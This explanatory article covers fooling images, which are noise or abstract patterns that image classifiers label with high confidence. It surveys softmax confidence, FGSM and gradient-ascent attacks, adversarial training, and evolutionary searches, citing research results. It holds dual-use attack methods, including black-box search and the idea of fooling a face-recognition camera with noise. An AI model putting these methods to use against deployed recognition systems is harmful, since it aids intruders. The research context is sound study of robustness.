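# Fooling images: noise inputs that image classifiers label with confidence

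## Image classifiers, confidence and the two kinds of adversarial input

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on many labelled pictures sets the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights. A classifier also gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1, which people tend to read as the chance that the answer is right.

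A fooling image is a picture that a classifier labels with high confidence even though a person can't recognise any of the classes in it. Some look like television static, others like abstract patterns. The term comes from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They produced images of both kinds that a leading network of the time assigned to everyday classes with more than 99% confidence. They also suggested that an intruder could show a face-recognition camera a patch of white noise instead of a copy of somebody's face, which would give bystanders little reason to suspect anything.

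Fooling images are one kind of adversarial input, which is an input designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The better-known kind is a real photograph with tiny alterations.

### From pixels to confidence

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, because each pixel needs three values. The network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function and repeats this layer after layer. The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The class with the largest logit is the classifier's answer.

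Logits are not probabilities, which have to be positive and sum to one, and Denker and LeCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, pointed out that the outputs of a typical network meet neither condition. The usual remedy is a function called softmax, which they credit to Bridle and Rumelhart. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

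The exponential in softmax makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. From here on, confidence means the softmax probability of a class, usually the one with the highest probability.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and ship, and a picture produces the logits 5, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1, so cat gets 148.4/152.1, or 97.6%. Now take a second picture with logits −5, −9 and −10. Each is exactly 10 lower than before. All three exponentials shrink by the same factor, about 22,000, the factor cancels in the division, and cat gets 97.6% again. The first picture scored well as a cat. The second scored badly as everything, and cat was merely the least bad of the three. Softmax erases that difference: confidence measures how the evidence for one listed class compares with the evidence for the others,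 and carries no information about whether any of them is in the picture. (Nor do the raw logits give a dependable reading of presence. Training through softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it leaves their overall level unfixed.)

Denker and Burges (1992), in *Image Segmentation and Recognition*, met this problem while building a reader for ZIP codes. Digits in ZIP codes can touch or break into pieces. In one of their examples, the top stroke of a 5 had come loose and joined the 1 that followed it. Their program therefore cut the image in several different ways and ran a single-digit recogniser on the pieces. But if softmax normalised the scores for each piece separately, the probabilities of the ten digits would add up to 100% even when the piece was not a well-formed digit, and the program would lose the information it needed to tell a good cut from a bad one. Denker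 and Burges instead kept the raw scores, multiplied them together for each complete reading of the code, and normalised once over all the readings of the image.

A classifier's confidence also may not match how often it is right. Denker and LeCun thought the most principled approach was to test the trained network on a separate "calibration" set of images and use the results to estimate how likely a given output was to be correct. This helps with images like those in the calibration set, but it gives little guidance on inputs unlike any of them, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs.

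### A list with no "none of these"

A softmax classifier always divides the full 100% among the classes on its list, even when the input belongs to none of them. Smieja and Mühlenbein illustrated this problem in the early 1990s with what they called the dog-paw test. In the test, a dog puts its paw on the unattended drawing board of a system that reads handwritten digits. The system should reject the input, but a softmax classifier with ten digit classes has no output that means rejection.

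The closest a digit classifier can come to rejecting a picture of a paw print is to give each digit a probability of 10%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a nearly uniform distribution like this as the desired response to a meaningless input. For networks with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, the desired response is for every output to be close to zero. Ordinary training teaches neither response, because every picture in the training set belongs to one of the classes. In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, the network models $p(y \mid X)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $X$. It does not model $p(X)$, the probability of meeting such an image at all, which would mark the paw print as out of place if it were low.

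### From "rubbish" to "fooling images"

Researchers working on handwriting recognition knew about this problem well before the current generation of networks. In 1989 Linden and Kindermann reported that a multilayer network could classify random patterns with as much confidence as genuine members of its classes. They found these patterns by freezing the trained weights and adjusting the input until the network gave the output they had chosen. This method produces what came to be called fooling images about 25 years later. *Handwritten Digit Recognition Using K Nearest-Neighbor, Radial-Basis Function, and Backpropagation Neural Networks* (Lee, 1991) compared three kinds of digit classifier on a large database. Their error rates were similarly low, but the standard neural network could produce false positives when the input was not a digit. The radial-basis network, whose units respond only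 near particular stored points, gave a better basis for rejecting ambiguous inputs.

The word "rubbish" was in print by 1993, in the title of Bromley and Denker's *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*. Like Linden and Kindermann before them, they showed the network non-digits during training. One training criterion for LeNet-5, a 1998 digit-reading network, also allowed for images from a background "rubbish" class. In this older usage, "rubbish" mostly meant stray marks and badly cut characters that a mail-sorting machine would encounter by accident.

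Researchers returned to the subject in December 2014, this time with an attacker in mind. Nguyen and colleagues used the term "fooling images", and in the same month Goodfellow and colleagues used "rubbish class examples" for degenerate inputs that a person would place in none of the classes in the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues credited Nguyen's group with making an old concept popular again under a new name. The terms differ slightly, because a rubbish class example is defined by human judgement and becomes a fooling image only when a classifier labels it with high confidence.

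### Altered photographs and meaningless images

Both papers responded to a discovery that Christian Szegedy and colleagues published in 2013. Szegedy's group could change the pixels of a correctly classified photograph so slightly that people saw no difference, but the network would give it a different label. Nguyen and colleagues cite an image of a lion that was relabeled as a library. This is a perturbation attack, which makes small changes to a real input and leaves its original content recognizable to a person.

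A classifier that mislabels a perturbed photograph of a lion has missed the correct label, but a fooling image matches none of the available labels, so any confident answer is a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues explain the difference by describing each class as a region in the space of all possible images. A perturbation moves a photograph just across a boundary into a neighbouring region, while a fooling image can lie deep inside a region and far from every training image.

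The two kinds of adversarial input are also found in different ways. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports Szegedy's observation that picking random points close to a photograph is an inefficient way to find a perturbation that fools the classifier, because few of those points do. Mistakes are much easier to find far from the training data, where random noise is often enough to cause one.

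There is no sharp line between the two. Goodfellow and colleagues altered a picture of a handwritten 4 by increasing amounts in a single adversarial direction. The 4 stayed legible after small changes but became unrecognizable after larger ones, and the network's predictions grew more extreme along the way. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) uses a stricter convention, under which an image no longer counts as an adversarial example once a person can see the alteration.

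The kind of input an attacker can use depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants only a particular label can use any image that produces it, but others must also meet another goal, such as keeping a picture recognisable to people or delivering a message over a radio link.

### The usual datasets and networks

Most experiments on fooling images use a handful of public datasets. MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits handwritten by American census employees and high-school students. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including frogs, trucks and airplanes. ImageNet is far larger. The version from its 2012 competition has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, some as narrow as a single breed of dog.

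The networks span about a decade. AlexNet, from 2012, is a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. Nguyen and colleagues used a ready-made copy whose first answer was wrong on 42.6% of ImageNet test images, a respectable error rate at the time but poor by current standards. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections that let signals skip layers. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

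### Gradients, targets and access

To change a classifier's answer, an attacker has to know whether to raise or lower each pixel value. The input gradient gives this direction. For each pixel value, it contains the rate at which a chosen score rises when that value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Training relies on the same calculation. Backpropagation works backwards from the network's output to find how its error depends on each weight, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights. The attacker leaves the weights fixed, continues the calculation back to the pixels, and adjusts the image.

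The score in question is often the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a softmax classifier the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the cat example above, it is about 0.02 if the picture really shows a cat and about 4 if it shows a dog. Goodfellow and colleagues turned the gradient of the loss into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

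$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $J$ the loss and $\nabla_x J$ the input gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. If the gradient at three pixels is 0.3, −0.02 and 1.5, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the pixels change by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01. Every pixel changes by the full $\epsilon$, even one that barely affects the loss. If the loss is roughly linear near $x$, no other change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel raises it more.

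With $\epsilon$ at 0.007, about the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record, the method changed the label that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, gave to a photograph. On CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon$ at 0.1, a convolutional network got 87.15% of the altered test images wrong and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Its confidence was almost no guide to whether it had labeled an altered image correctly.

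FGSM as written is an untargeted attack: it pushes the picture away from the correct label, and any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the label, called the target class, in advance. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* states Szegedy's original version formally. Given an input $x$ and a target label $t$ that differs from the classifier's own answer, the attacker looks for the smallest change $r$ for which the classifier labels $x + r$ as $t$. FGSM is easy to adapt to this goal by lowering the loss for $t$ instead of raising the loss for $y$. The distinction also applies to fooling images and matters when comparing results because, as Goodfellow and colleagues observe, making a meaningless image that the network assigns to one particular class is harder than finding one that it confidently assigns to any class.

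All of this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's weights and can run backpropagation through it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be a full set of probabilities or just the winning label. This attacker can alter the image repeatedly and keep the changes that raise the confidence, or build the adversarial input on a different model whose weights are available and hope that it also works on the target. Szegedy's group had found that a fairly large share of their perturbed images carried over to other networks. It is less clear how far an attacker can count on this, because *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* found that small perturbations carried over between deep ImageNet networks much less often than earlier work on MNIST had suggested.

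## Making fooling images by following the gradient from noise

The simplest way to look for a fooling image is to give a classifier random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues measured how often this works without optimisation. They drew every pixel value independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted a mistake whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5. They ran 10,000 of these images through each MNIST classifier and 1,000 through a CIFAR-10 network. Most of the classifiers were maxout networks, in which each unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and passes on the largest.

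| Classifier | Dataset | Noise images counted as mistakes | Average confidence on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (one layer of weights) | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Replacing softmax with separate yes-or-no outputs, known as sigmoids, cut the mistakes by about 30 percentage points, but the classifier still labelled two-thirds of the noise as digits, so softmax accounts for only part of the problem. Softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, also labelled most of the noise as digits, so the mistakes don't require depth. A radial-basis network was the only classifier that made none.

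Much of the noise fell outside the brightness range of an ordinary image file. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 in the paper's other MNIST experiments, but only about 34% of draws from this normal distribution land in that range. The appendix describing the noise test doesn't mention clipping. An attacker who has to supply a real image file would need to clip or rescale the noise, which could change the success rate.

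The false positives were also spread unevenly across classes. On MNIST, the maxout network labeled 45.3% of them as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were labeled as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. Plain noise is therefore enough for an attacker who will accept any label, but not for one who wants "airplane", since zero airplanes in 1,000 draws suggests that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would produce one.

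### One step towards a chosen class

To reach a particular class, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed drawing a noise image $x$ and moving it once in the direction that raises the probability of the target class $i$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\nabla_x\, p(y = i \mid x)$$

If the result doesn't fool the network, the attacker draws new noise and tries again. On CIFAR-10, a single try succeeded 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes. Airplanes had the lowest success rate, at 24.7%. Every try succeeded for frogs and trucks, even though the network had never labeled plain noise as a truck. How often the network assigns a class to plain noise is evidently a poor predictor of how hard that class is to reach with the gradient.

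If each try succeeds independently with probability $q$, it takes $1/q$ tries on average to get one success. For airplanes that is 1/0.247, or about four. Ten tries in a row would all fail about 6% of the time, and 17 tries give a 99% chance of at least one success. This takes very little computation, because each try needs only one gradient calculation and a check of the result.

The paper is inconsistent about what the step was. The text adds the gradient itself, as in the formula, but the caption to the airplane images describes a gradient sign step, as in FGSM. The choice could matter a good deal. If $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$, the gradient of a softmax probability is

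$$\nabla_x p_i = p_i \Big( \nabla_x z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j \Big)$$

and the factor $p_i$ in front makes it tiny whenever the network gives the target class almost no probability. Suppose a noise image starts at 99% frog and 0.01% airplane. The gradient towards "airplane" is then multiplied by 0.0001, and adding it barely changes the image unless $\epsilon$ is enormous. A sign step doesn't have this problem, because it ignores the size of the gradient. The appendix gives no value for $\epsilon$, so anyone repeating the experiment has to choose both the kind of step and its size.

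A strong enough step could in principle turn the noise into an actual airplane, and the network would then be right to label it as one. Goodfellow and colleagues printed a random selection of the airplane images so that readers could see they were still static. In that selection, an image counted as a success if the network's confidence was at least 50%, a much lower threshold than the 99% that Nguyen's group usually reported. Goodfellow and colleagues also expected the method to do worse on datasets with more classes, because a step that raises one class may accidentally raise another. They thought the long evolutionary searches of Nguyen's group were overkill, "or perhaps only needed on ImageNet". A maxout network that had learned to reject all plain Gaussian noise still accepted noise with one gradient sign step added.

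### Many steps

An attacker who wants near-certainty can repeat the step, recomputing the gradient each time the image moves. This is gradient ascent. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to an ImageNet network a year before the term "fooling image" appeared, and for a different purpose. They wanted to see what the network had learned about each class, so they looked for the image $I$ that maximises

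$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, $\lVert I \rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets how much that sum counts. They had subtracted the average training picture from their data, so a pixel value of zero meant "average". They started with zero everywhere and added the average picture back at the end.

The second term is an example of regularisation, which means favouring some images over others regardless of the class. Its effect is easiest to see in a single step of size $\eta$:

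$$I \leftarrow (1 - 2\eta\lambda)\, I + \eta\, \nabla S_c(I)$$

Each step shrinks the whole image slightly towards the average picture and then adds the gradient. A pixel that doesn't affect the class score therefore fades to its average value. If the process converges, the two effects balance and $I = \nabla S_c(I) / 2\lambda$, so each pixel differs from the average in proportion to how strongly it affects the score.

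Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit because a softmax probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. In the earlier example, logits of 5, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship gave cat 97.6%. Lowering dog and ship by 5 each raises cat to 99.98%, although the picture contains no more evidence of a cat. When Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability instead, the results were "not visually prominent". The logit images had some recognisable parts, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles.

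Simonyan and colleagues didn't report the network's confidence in these images. To find out how thoroughly such images could fool a network, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure with some changes, including maximising the softmax probability. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/255, about one brightness level in an ordinary image file, and followed the gradient until the network was 99.99% confident. They show the results for 20 classes, and most are unrecognisable. Different draws of the starting noise led to different final images for the same class, so there are many such images.

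The same network was rarely this confident about real photographs. Its median confidence was 60.3% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and 86.7% on the ones it classified correctly, which is still lower than its confidence in the unrecognisable images.

Nguyen and colleagues then added regularisation in three different strengths:

- Shrinking the image by 1% at every step gave more recognisable pictures and an average confidence of 98.591%.
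- In a second version they shrank it by only 0.1% but also blurred it slightly after each step and set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero.
- In a third they blurred a little more and took smaller gradient steps. Shrinking and blurring don't depend on the step size, so they now had much more influence than the gradient. Many classes never reached 99%, but some of the pictures were clearer.

Blurring helps because it removes fine pixel-by-pixel patterns before they can build up, while leaving broad shapes and patches of colour. Regularisation therefore makes the images more recognisable but lowers the network's confidence, whereas somebody making fooling images wants high confidence in an unrecognisable image. The confidence drops only slightly at first, and at 98.591% it was still higher than for most real photographs. Nobody outside the research group rated how recognisable the pictures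 were.

Newer networks have the same weakness. *SPOOF* (2025) reproduced fooling images on AlexNet and extended the attack to ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. It used trial and error instead of gradients.

### Classifiers whose gradients draw objects

If gradient ascent produces a picture that people also recognise as the target class, the classifier's answer is reasonable and the picture is not a fooling image. Regularising the image makes this outcome more likely. Training the classifier differently can have a similar effect, even without regularising the image.

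The change is adversarial training. For each training picture, the procedure looks for the small alteration that most increases the loss, and then trains the network to give the correct label anyway. Formally, it chooses the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

where $\delta$ is the alteration, $\varepsilon$ limits its size and $L_\theta$ is the loss.

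Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ResNet-50 networks with and without adversarial training. Starting from noise or photographs, they used plain gradient ascent to activate single units in the layer just before the logits. With the standard networks, the activation rose easily, but the images looked meaningless and often still resembled their starting points. With the adversarially trained networks, recognisable features appeared, and a given unit produced the same concept from different starting points. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found the same contrast even with a faster form of adversarial training that computes each alteration in one step.

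A likely reason is that many tiny, coordinated pixel changes can add up to a large change in a standard network's scores. Adversarial training penalises a network for responding to such changes. Gradient ascent has to alter the picture visibly to change the scores of a network trained this way, and in practice many of the visible changes look like parts of objects.

Engstrom and colleagues activated internal units rather than raising a class score. The same research group raised class scores in a companion paper, *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). They used an ImageNet network trained to resist alterations of size up to 3, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. They then altered a starting image over 60 gradient steps, allowing a total change of up to 40 by the same measure. The randomly selected examples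 include recognisable animals and objects from many classes, although the classifier was only 45% accurate.

Santurkar and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the real pictures of each class and drew the starting image from it, so the image already had some of the class's typical colours and layout. Their results are therefore weaker evidence of what the method produces from plain noise than those of Engstrom and colleagues, who did start from it.

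Two standard measures of picture quality gave conflicting results on ImageNet. The Inception Score is higher when a separate classifier labels the pictures confidently and the pictures cover many classes. Santurkar and colleagues' pictures scored 259.0, ahead of the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. Their pictures scored 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. They attribute the conflict to their pictures being essentially adversarial examples, which are likely to also work on the classifier that computes the Inception Score. A classifier's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a picture is no longer a fooling image.

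Even a recognisable result shows only what the classifier relies on, which may not be the object. Santurkar and colleagues trained one network, with a different limit on the alterations, to tell horses from zebras. It seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and using its gradients to turn zebras into horses didn't work as expected. The gradients of adversarially trained classifiers are still useful elsewhere. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used them to steer a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, and got better pictures than with a standard classifier.

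Gradient ascent can also produce recognisable pictures from a classifier that hasn't been adversarially trained. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built a classifier that takes four copies of a picture at different resolutions, each with random noise and small shifts, and combines the predictions of several of its layers. They ran the same ascent against three CIFAR-100 classifiers, taking 400 gradient steps from a plain grey image. It produced noise against a standard ResNet-152, suggestive patterns against the leading adversarially trained model, and recognisable pictures against their own classifier. The other two classifiers also classified the apple image made against theirs as an apple, whereas the images made against those two were classified as intended only by the classifier they were made against.

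Fort and Lakshminarayanan offered this as support for what they called the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis: if attacks on a model typically look meaningful to people, the model will also be hard to attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, put this to the test with perturbation attacks of at most 8/255 per pixel. The classifier's randomness and its way of combining layers had hidden useful gradients from the standard attacks. Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and built the attack on a version with a simpler combining rule. Accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. (These are corrected figures. A bug in the first version of their report had allowed perturbations larger than the limit.)

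They conclude that robust classifiers often have gradients that make sense to people, but that a classifier can have such gradients without being robust. A recognizable picture made from a blank start is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is safe from fooling images. It is the result of one search, and a different search may still find static that the classifier labels with confidence.

### Changing how the image is built

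The ascent can produce recognisable pictures without any change to the classifier. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers at once, but they built the picture as a sum of layers, ranging from a single block of colour to the full 224 by 224 pixels, instead of adjusting pixels directly. They also shifted the picture and added noise during the ascent. After 50 steps the pictures resembled their target classes, and the chatbots GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced named the content correctly in all eight cases.

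Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, developed this into a general method. They write the picture as

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \tanh\Big( \sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r) \Big)$$

where $P_r$ is a layer of $r$ by $r$ pixels, $\mathrm{resize}_{224}$ enlarges it to full size, and tanh keeps the brightness between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent adjusts all the layers together. The score to be raised isn't a class score but the match between the picture and a written description, according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text.

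The layers can still produce static, because the finest one could hold any pattern on its own, but they make it slower to build. Suppose one value in a coarse layer controls a block of 16 pixels. Its gradient is roughly the sum of the 16 pixel gradients. If all 16 pixels should get brighter, the coarse value changes about 16 times as fast as a single pixel would, but if half should get brighter and half darker, the gradients cancel and the coarse value doesn't change. Building static requires neighbouring pixels to change in different directions, so broad shapes grow first. Fort and Whitaker say that a complete theory of why the method works is still missing.

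Direct pixel optimisation against CLIP gave the usual noise-like pattern. Averaging over random shifts, added noise and three CLIP models gave some structure, but the picture became coherent only after the layers were added. The full method took 100 steps and a few seconds on one graphics processor. Quality varied between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. The evidence is mostly printed examples, with no test of what people saw in them.

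With the same models and the same target, gradient ascent can end in static or in a coherent scene, depending on how the search represents the image. The noise-like result therefore depends on both the classifier and the search. It proves that the classifier accepts static, but not that static is all the classifier has learned.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, changed the optimisation for the opposite purpose. They wanted images that a classifier accepts with high confidence but that differ from its training data. Instead of running a new ascent for every image, they trained a second network, a generator, to produce such images on demand. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and the generator learns by minimising

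$$\alpha L_{\mathrm{KL}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \gamma L_{\mathrm{Cosine}} + \delta L_{\mathrm{Ortho}}$$

The first two terms compare the classifier's output with a target of 100% for the chosen class. For this target, Kullback-Leibler divergence in its usual direction and cross-entropy both equal $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the chosen class, so both terms push confidence up. The last two terms discourage the generator from producing the same image repeatedly. None of the four measures distance from the training data, so the loss doesn't require the images to differ from that data.

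Suhail and Sethi tested the method on small convolutional classifiers for four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The classifiers labeled the examples shown in the paper with close to 100% confidence. Suhail and Sethi describe these images as distinctly different from anything in the training data, but they asked no one else to label them. They also report no overall success rate.

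Gradient steps can also turn a real photograph into noise. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reversed the usual limit on a perturbation attack by requiring the image to end up at least a given distance from the original while the classifier keeps its original, correct label. Each step lowers the loss for that label, and whenever the image comes too close to the original, the procedure pushes it back out. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 kept its label at about 100% confidence out to a distance of 16, by which point the photographs had become coloured noise. That distance corresponds to a typical change of 0.29 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

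In a pilot with five people, accuracy fell from 85% on the untouched photographs to 8% at that distance. The 8% comes from only 12 answers, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. The images were also fairly specific to the network used to make them. At the second-largest distance in the test, a second CIFAR-10 network gave the original label to only half of the images made with ResNet-18. With larger networks on ImageNet photographs, the share was about 10%.

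Borji also attacked an adversarially trained network, which got 45% of test images right under an ordinary perturbation attack. It kept its label on every image at the largest distance, as the undefended network did. This is compatible with the recognisable pictures that Engstrom and Santurkar obtained from such networks, because Borji's search has to move far from a recognisable picture and theirs did not. The pilot participants saw only images made against the ordinary ResNet-18, so it is still unknown whether people would find the images made against the adversarially trained network just as unreadable.

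## Making fooling images by trial and error

A black-box attacker can't use gradient ascent, but can make thousands of random changes to an image, keeping each one only if it raises the classifier's confidence in the target class. This can raise the confidence just as far as gradient ascent would. The classifier has to report its confidence, because the label alone wouldn't show any progress until it changed.

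Nguyen and colleagues found most of their fooling images by this kind of search. They had hoped that selecting images for high confidence would produce recognisable pictures, and hadn't set out to fool the network.

### One champion per class

Their search method was MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that works on all the classes at once. For ImageNet it keeps an archive of 1,000 images, one per class. Each is the champion of its class, meaning the image that has scored highest for that class so far. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

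1. Pick one image from the archive at random.
2. Copy it and make random changes to the copy, known as mutations.
3. Run the copy through the network, which returns a confidence for every class.
4. Wherever the copy beats the champion of a class, put the copy in its place.

If the starfish champion scores 40% for starfish and a mutated copy of the tennis-ball champion scores 45%, the copy becomes the new starfish champion. One copy can also become the champion for several classes at once, so related classes often end up with similar champions. In one run, a single type of image scored highly for three kinds of lizard, and another did so for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. A second run produced different images for the same classes. Nguyen and colleagues report that searching for each class separately gave the same results but took more computation.

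### Evolving pixels and evolving patterns

What a mutation does to a picture depends on how the algorithm stores it. Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways, which they call encodings.

Direct encoding stores each pixel value separately and starts from random noise. Each value has a 10% chance of mutating at first, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. The ImageNet pictures had 196,608 values (256 by 256 pixels with three values each), so the first copies differed from their parents in about 19,700 values on average. That average would fall to about 19 after 10,000 generations and below one after 15,000, when many copies would be identical to their parents.

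Indirect encoding stores a small program that draws the picture. Nguyen and colleagues used a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, and is run once for every pixel. Its units apply simple functions such as sines and Gaussian bell curves, and evolution alters the units, their connections and the weights. A bell curve is symmetric about its centre, so applying it to the horizontal coordinate makes the left half of the image mirror the right. A sine of the vertical coordinate draws horizontal stripes. If the stripes follow $\sin(10y)$, a single mutation that changes the 10 to 20 doubles their number. Under direct encoding, the same change would take thousands of coordinated mutations.

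Pattern networks can draw things that people recognise. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had bred such images by choosing the ones they liked, and had named the results. AlexNet's top label for these images was often related to the name. So if evolution with this encoding produced unrecognisable images, the encoding alone could not be the cause.

### What the search found

On MNIST, both encodings succeeded quickly. In fewer than 50 generations, every run with direct encoding had an image for each digit that the classifier labeled with at least 99.99% confidence. By generation 200, the median confidence was 99.99% with either encoding. The directly encoded images looked like static. The pattern networks produced strokes and bars that didn't look like digits, though some designs recurred. Images for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and images for "2" tended to have a horizontal bar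 in the lower half.

Direct encoding did much worse on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. Pattern networks reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's confidence on photographs it classified correctly.

Even the pattern networks did poorly on about 130 dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that ImageNet has so many pictures of dogs and cats that the classifier may have learned these classes better, which would make it harder to fool. The second is that softmax may be responsible, because an image that raises the score for one breed of spaniel is likely to raise the scores for other spaniels too, and if ten breeds have equal logits, none of them can get more than 10%. Under the second explanation,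 the classifier is just as easily fooled into treating a meaningless image as a dog, but its confidence is split among breeds. Adding up the confidence of all the dog classes for each image would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Where the patterns come from

Many of the pattern-network images contain features of the target class. The one for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, "starfish" has orange on watery blue, and "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues say that people wouldn't guess the label from the image, but can often see the resemblance once they know it. They explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish the class from others, and can leave out the rest of the object.

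The images also repeat the same parts many times. Pattern networks produce repetition naturally, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand to test whether they affected the classifier's confidence. In many images the confidence fell a little, so the extra copies had been contributing to it. A classifier that had learned the overall structure of a remote control should lose confidence when the buttons repeat endlessly. They conclude that such classifiers tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than how whole objects fit together.

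Goodfellow and colleagues, who thought evolution was unnecessary, also disagreed with Nguyen about the patterns. They argued that the geometric structure came from preferences built into the search, and that inputs without it could cause false positives just as well. Nguyen's results partly support them. The same AlexNet labelled static with at least 99% confidence in 45 classes, so high confidence didn't require geometry. The encoding made the images regular, but a pattern network can draw stripes in any colour, and only selection by the classifier explains why the baseball image ended up with red ones on white.

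The large gap between 88.11% and 21.59% on ImageNet still needs explaining. Either structured images are better at fooling a large network, or they are only easier to find. A longer search with direct encoding could help show which is true, but it took more than ten years for one to appear.

### Images that carry over to other networks

To test whether fooling images exploit only the accidents of one network's training, Nguyen and colleagues first used pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. On average, 64.4% of the pattern-network images made against one ImageNet network got the same top label from the other, but both networks gave that label at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the images. On MNIST, the two figures were 46.0% and 27.3%.

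Fooling images kept their label less often when tested on a different architecture. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. With 1,000 classes, chance agreement would be about 0.1% if the labels were evenly spread. The networks had therefore learned some of the same features, but an attacker who sends a single image to an unfamiliar network will usually fail.

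Evolution can still find fooling images when networks are combined as a defence, so that one image has to fool them all. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet and evolved images to raise that average. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image at 90% or more, and the median was 65.2%. For the average to reach 90%, each network must give the class at least 70%, because the other two can give at most 100% each. However, CaffeNet is a slightly modified AlexNet, so the three networks were less varied than they could have been.

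### One pixel at a time

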